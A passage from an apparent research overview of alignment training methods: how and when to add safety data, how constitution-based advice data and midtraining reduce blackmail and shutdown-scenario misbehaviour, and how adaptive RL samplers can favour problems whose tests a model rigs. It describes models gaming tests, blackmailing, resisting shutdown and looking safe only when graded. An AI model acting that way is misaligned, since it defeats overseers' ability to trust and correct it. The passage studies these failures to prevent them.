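Showing the model good behaviour helped much less than also showing it the reasons for that behaviour. The advice data matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though it contained only conversations and the test required the model to act. The advice data also generalized better. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure of misaligned behaviour.

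The quality of the training data also mattered. Claude rewrote each response in the advice data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In a different experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also varied the mixture of reinforcement learning environments. They added more varied system prompts and definitions of tools that were useless for the task to ordinary harmlessness prompts, leaving the users' requests unchanged. Mixing these environments with the simple ones produced a small but significant increase in how quickly the model improved on the dilemmas. The same mechanism that leads to reward seeking may explain this benefit. Training on varied environments reinforces whatever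 works in all of them, which includes behaving safely if the rewards are sound.

Kutasov and colleagues always placed the documents before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so their comparisons show the effect of including the documents, not of putting them first. To test whether the gains would last, they prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model and trained each with reinforcement learning. The versions that had started with better alignment data kept their lead, and their behaviour continued to improve. But these environments targeted harmlessness, so reinforcement learning encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the earlier training. It is less clear whether the gains would survive a long run on mathematics or code, and the researchers don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack environments that encourage it.

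Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, train a model on documents about its intended values after pretraining but before alignment fine-tuning. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment in which two models learned identical preferences about cheese. One had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. The first model then took more pro-American positions on policy, while the second came to prefer accessible products in areas such as art and fashion.

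So earlier training can determine what a model learns from the same later examples. The method also lowered misbehaviour in shutdown scenarios from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B. But it hasn't been tested under reinforcement learning, and these figures don't show whether the documents would work as well if the model were trained on them last.

### Safety training before, during or after task training

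There is a theoretical case for putting safety training first. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects which patterns training amplifies, and describes a rich-get-richer effect. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 2% of rollouts and with an exploit in 1%, and both earn full reward. The honest method appears in twice as many reinforced rollouts, so its lead tends to grow. If the starting rates are swapped, the same training favours the exploit. Early safety training could determine which method starts ahead, whereas late safety training would have to reverse an established behaviour.

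The argument for putting safety training last is that no later training can erode it. But if the model has already become a reward seeker, safety training may teach it only what the safety grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change a model's beliefs about what earns reward without changing its preferences. When it expected to be graded, such a model would look as safe as one whose preferences had changed.

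Later training can undo a habit from an earlier stage. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned social deduction games by supervised fine-tuning and then RLVR. In Chameleon, most players know a secret word and must hint at it without revealing it. Fine-tuning cut the share of their speeches that named the word from 90% to 28%. During RLVR they partly reverted, and the share that gave the word itself as the clue rose from 5% to 20%. Between steps 180 and 240, the win rate in training games rose from 81.1% to 85.6%, while the rate in other games fell from 54.4% to 44.7%.

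Naming a secret word is a mistake in play rather than dishonesty, so the results of a separate honesty test are more relevant. In that test, fine-tuning also reduced outright falsification from 62% to 47% of dialogues. There is no corresponding figure after RLVR, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement lasted.

Mixing safety data into task training has better support. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI added a small share of realistic conversations to its regular reinforcement learning, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness about reasoning. The model improved on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved results outside health. Later harmful fine-tuning eroded the traits less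 than in the baseline model.

This shows that a small share of these conversations can produce a measurable benefit, but not that mixing them in works better than saving them for a final stage. Testing that would require a run with the same conversations at the end. A full comparison would also include a run with them at the start, keep total data and compute equal, and test honesty with and without signs that a grader is present.

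An adaptive sampler can also unintentionally reduce the share of safety prompts in training. Suppose 10% of the prompts in a pool are harmful requests, which the model correctly refuses 99% of the time, and the rest are mathematics problems, which it solves half the time. With right-or-wrong rewards and eight responses per prompt, only 8% of the safety prompts produce a mix of right and wrong responses, compared with 99% of the mathematics prompts. If the sampler discards groups of responses whose rewards are all the same, safety prompts make up less than 1% of the training batch. If the refusal rate falls to 90%, their share rises to about 6%.

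The filter therefore restores safety training only after the model has started answering prompts it should refuse. Reserving places in each update for safety prompts would reveal this decline sooner and limit the amount of mathematics training, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem under GRPO, because a group of eight correct refusals still gives no gradient. On-policy distillation from an earlier, safer checkpoint could provide a training signal even when every response gets the same reward.

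### Samplers that find exploitable prompts

The same preference for mixed rewards may lead a sampler to prompts that the model has just begun to exploit. This is an inference from how the samplers work, not an experimental finding. For example, a coding problem may be impossible as written but have tests that the model can rig. At first the model fails every time, and the sampler skips the problem. Once the model discovers the exploit, some rollouts succeed, so the problem looks learnable. Every success comes from the exploit, so the update reinforces it.

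Suppose such problems make up 5% of a pool. Another 19% are sound problems that the model solves half the time, and it always or never solves the rest. If the sampler keeps only mixed groups of 16 rollouts, the training batch changes as follows:

| Success rate through the exploit | Exploitable problems in the training batch |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 30% | 21% |
| 95% | 13% |
| 100% | 0% |

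Uniform sampling would keep exploitable problems at 5% of the batch throughout, but comparing the shares exaggerates the danger, because groups whose responses all get the same reward add nothing to the gradient under either method. When the exploit works 30% of the time, a uniformly sampled batch of 512 groups has about 26 exploitable and 97 sound groups with a gradient, while the filtered batch has about 106 and 406. Filtering therefore speeds up learning of the exploit and of the sound problems by the same factor. The exploitable share of the groups with a gradient grows only if the model masters the sound problems first.

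Other scoring rules favour exploits more directly. The regret score in *Frontier Learning* is highest when exactly one rollout in a group succeeds, so the first successful exploit would give a problem top priority. TrajVal favours problems whose success rate rises quickly. A problem that rises from 0% to 60% through an exploit would score 0.60, almost twice as much as one that rises from 20% to 60% through honest learning. A static filter on the starting model's success rates would have excluded the impossible problem permanently, but an adaptive sampler can bring it back as soon as the exploit works.

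The closest experimental evidence comes from rubric-based training, where giving extra weight to criteria with varied scores, as in POW3R, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. A direct test could add a known set of exploitable problems to a pool, train one model with uniform sampling and another with adaptive sampling for the same number of rollouts, and measure how often each model cheats on new problems.

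Until someone runs such a test, a sudden rise from zero successes on a problem is a reason to read the rollouts before sampling that problem more often. A sampler could also choose problems using a stricter check than the one that supplies the reward. Favoring problems whose gradients align with those of trusted validation problems might filter out some exploits, but only if the same exploits don't earn reward on the validation problems.
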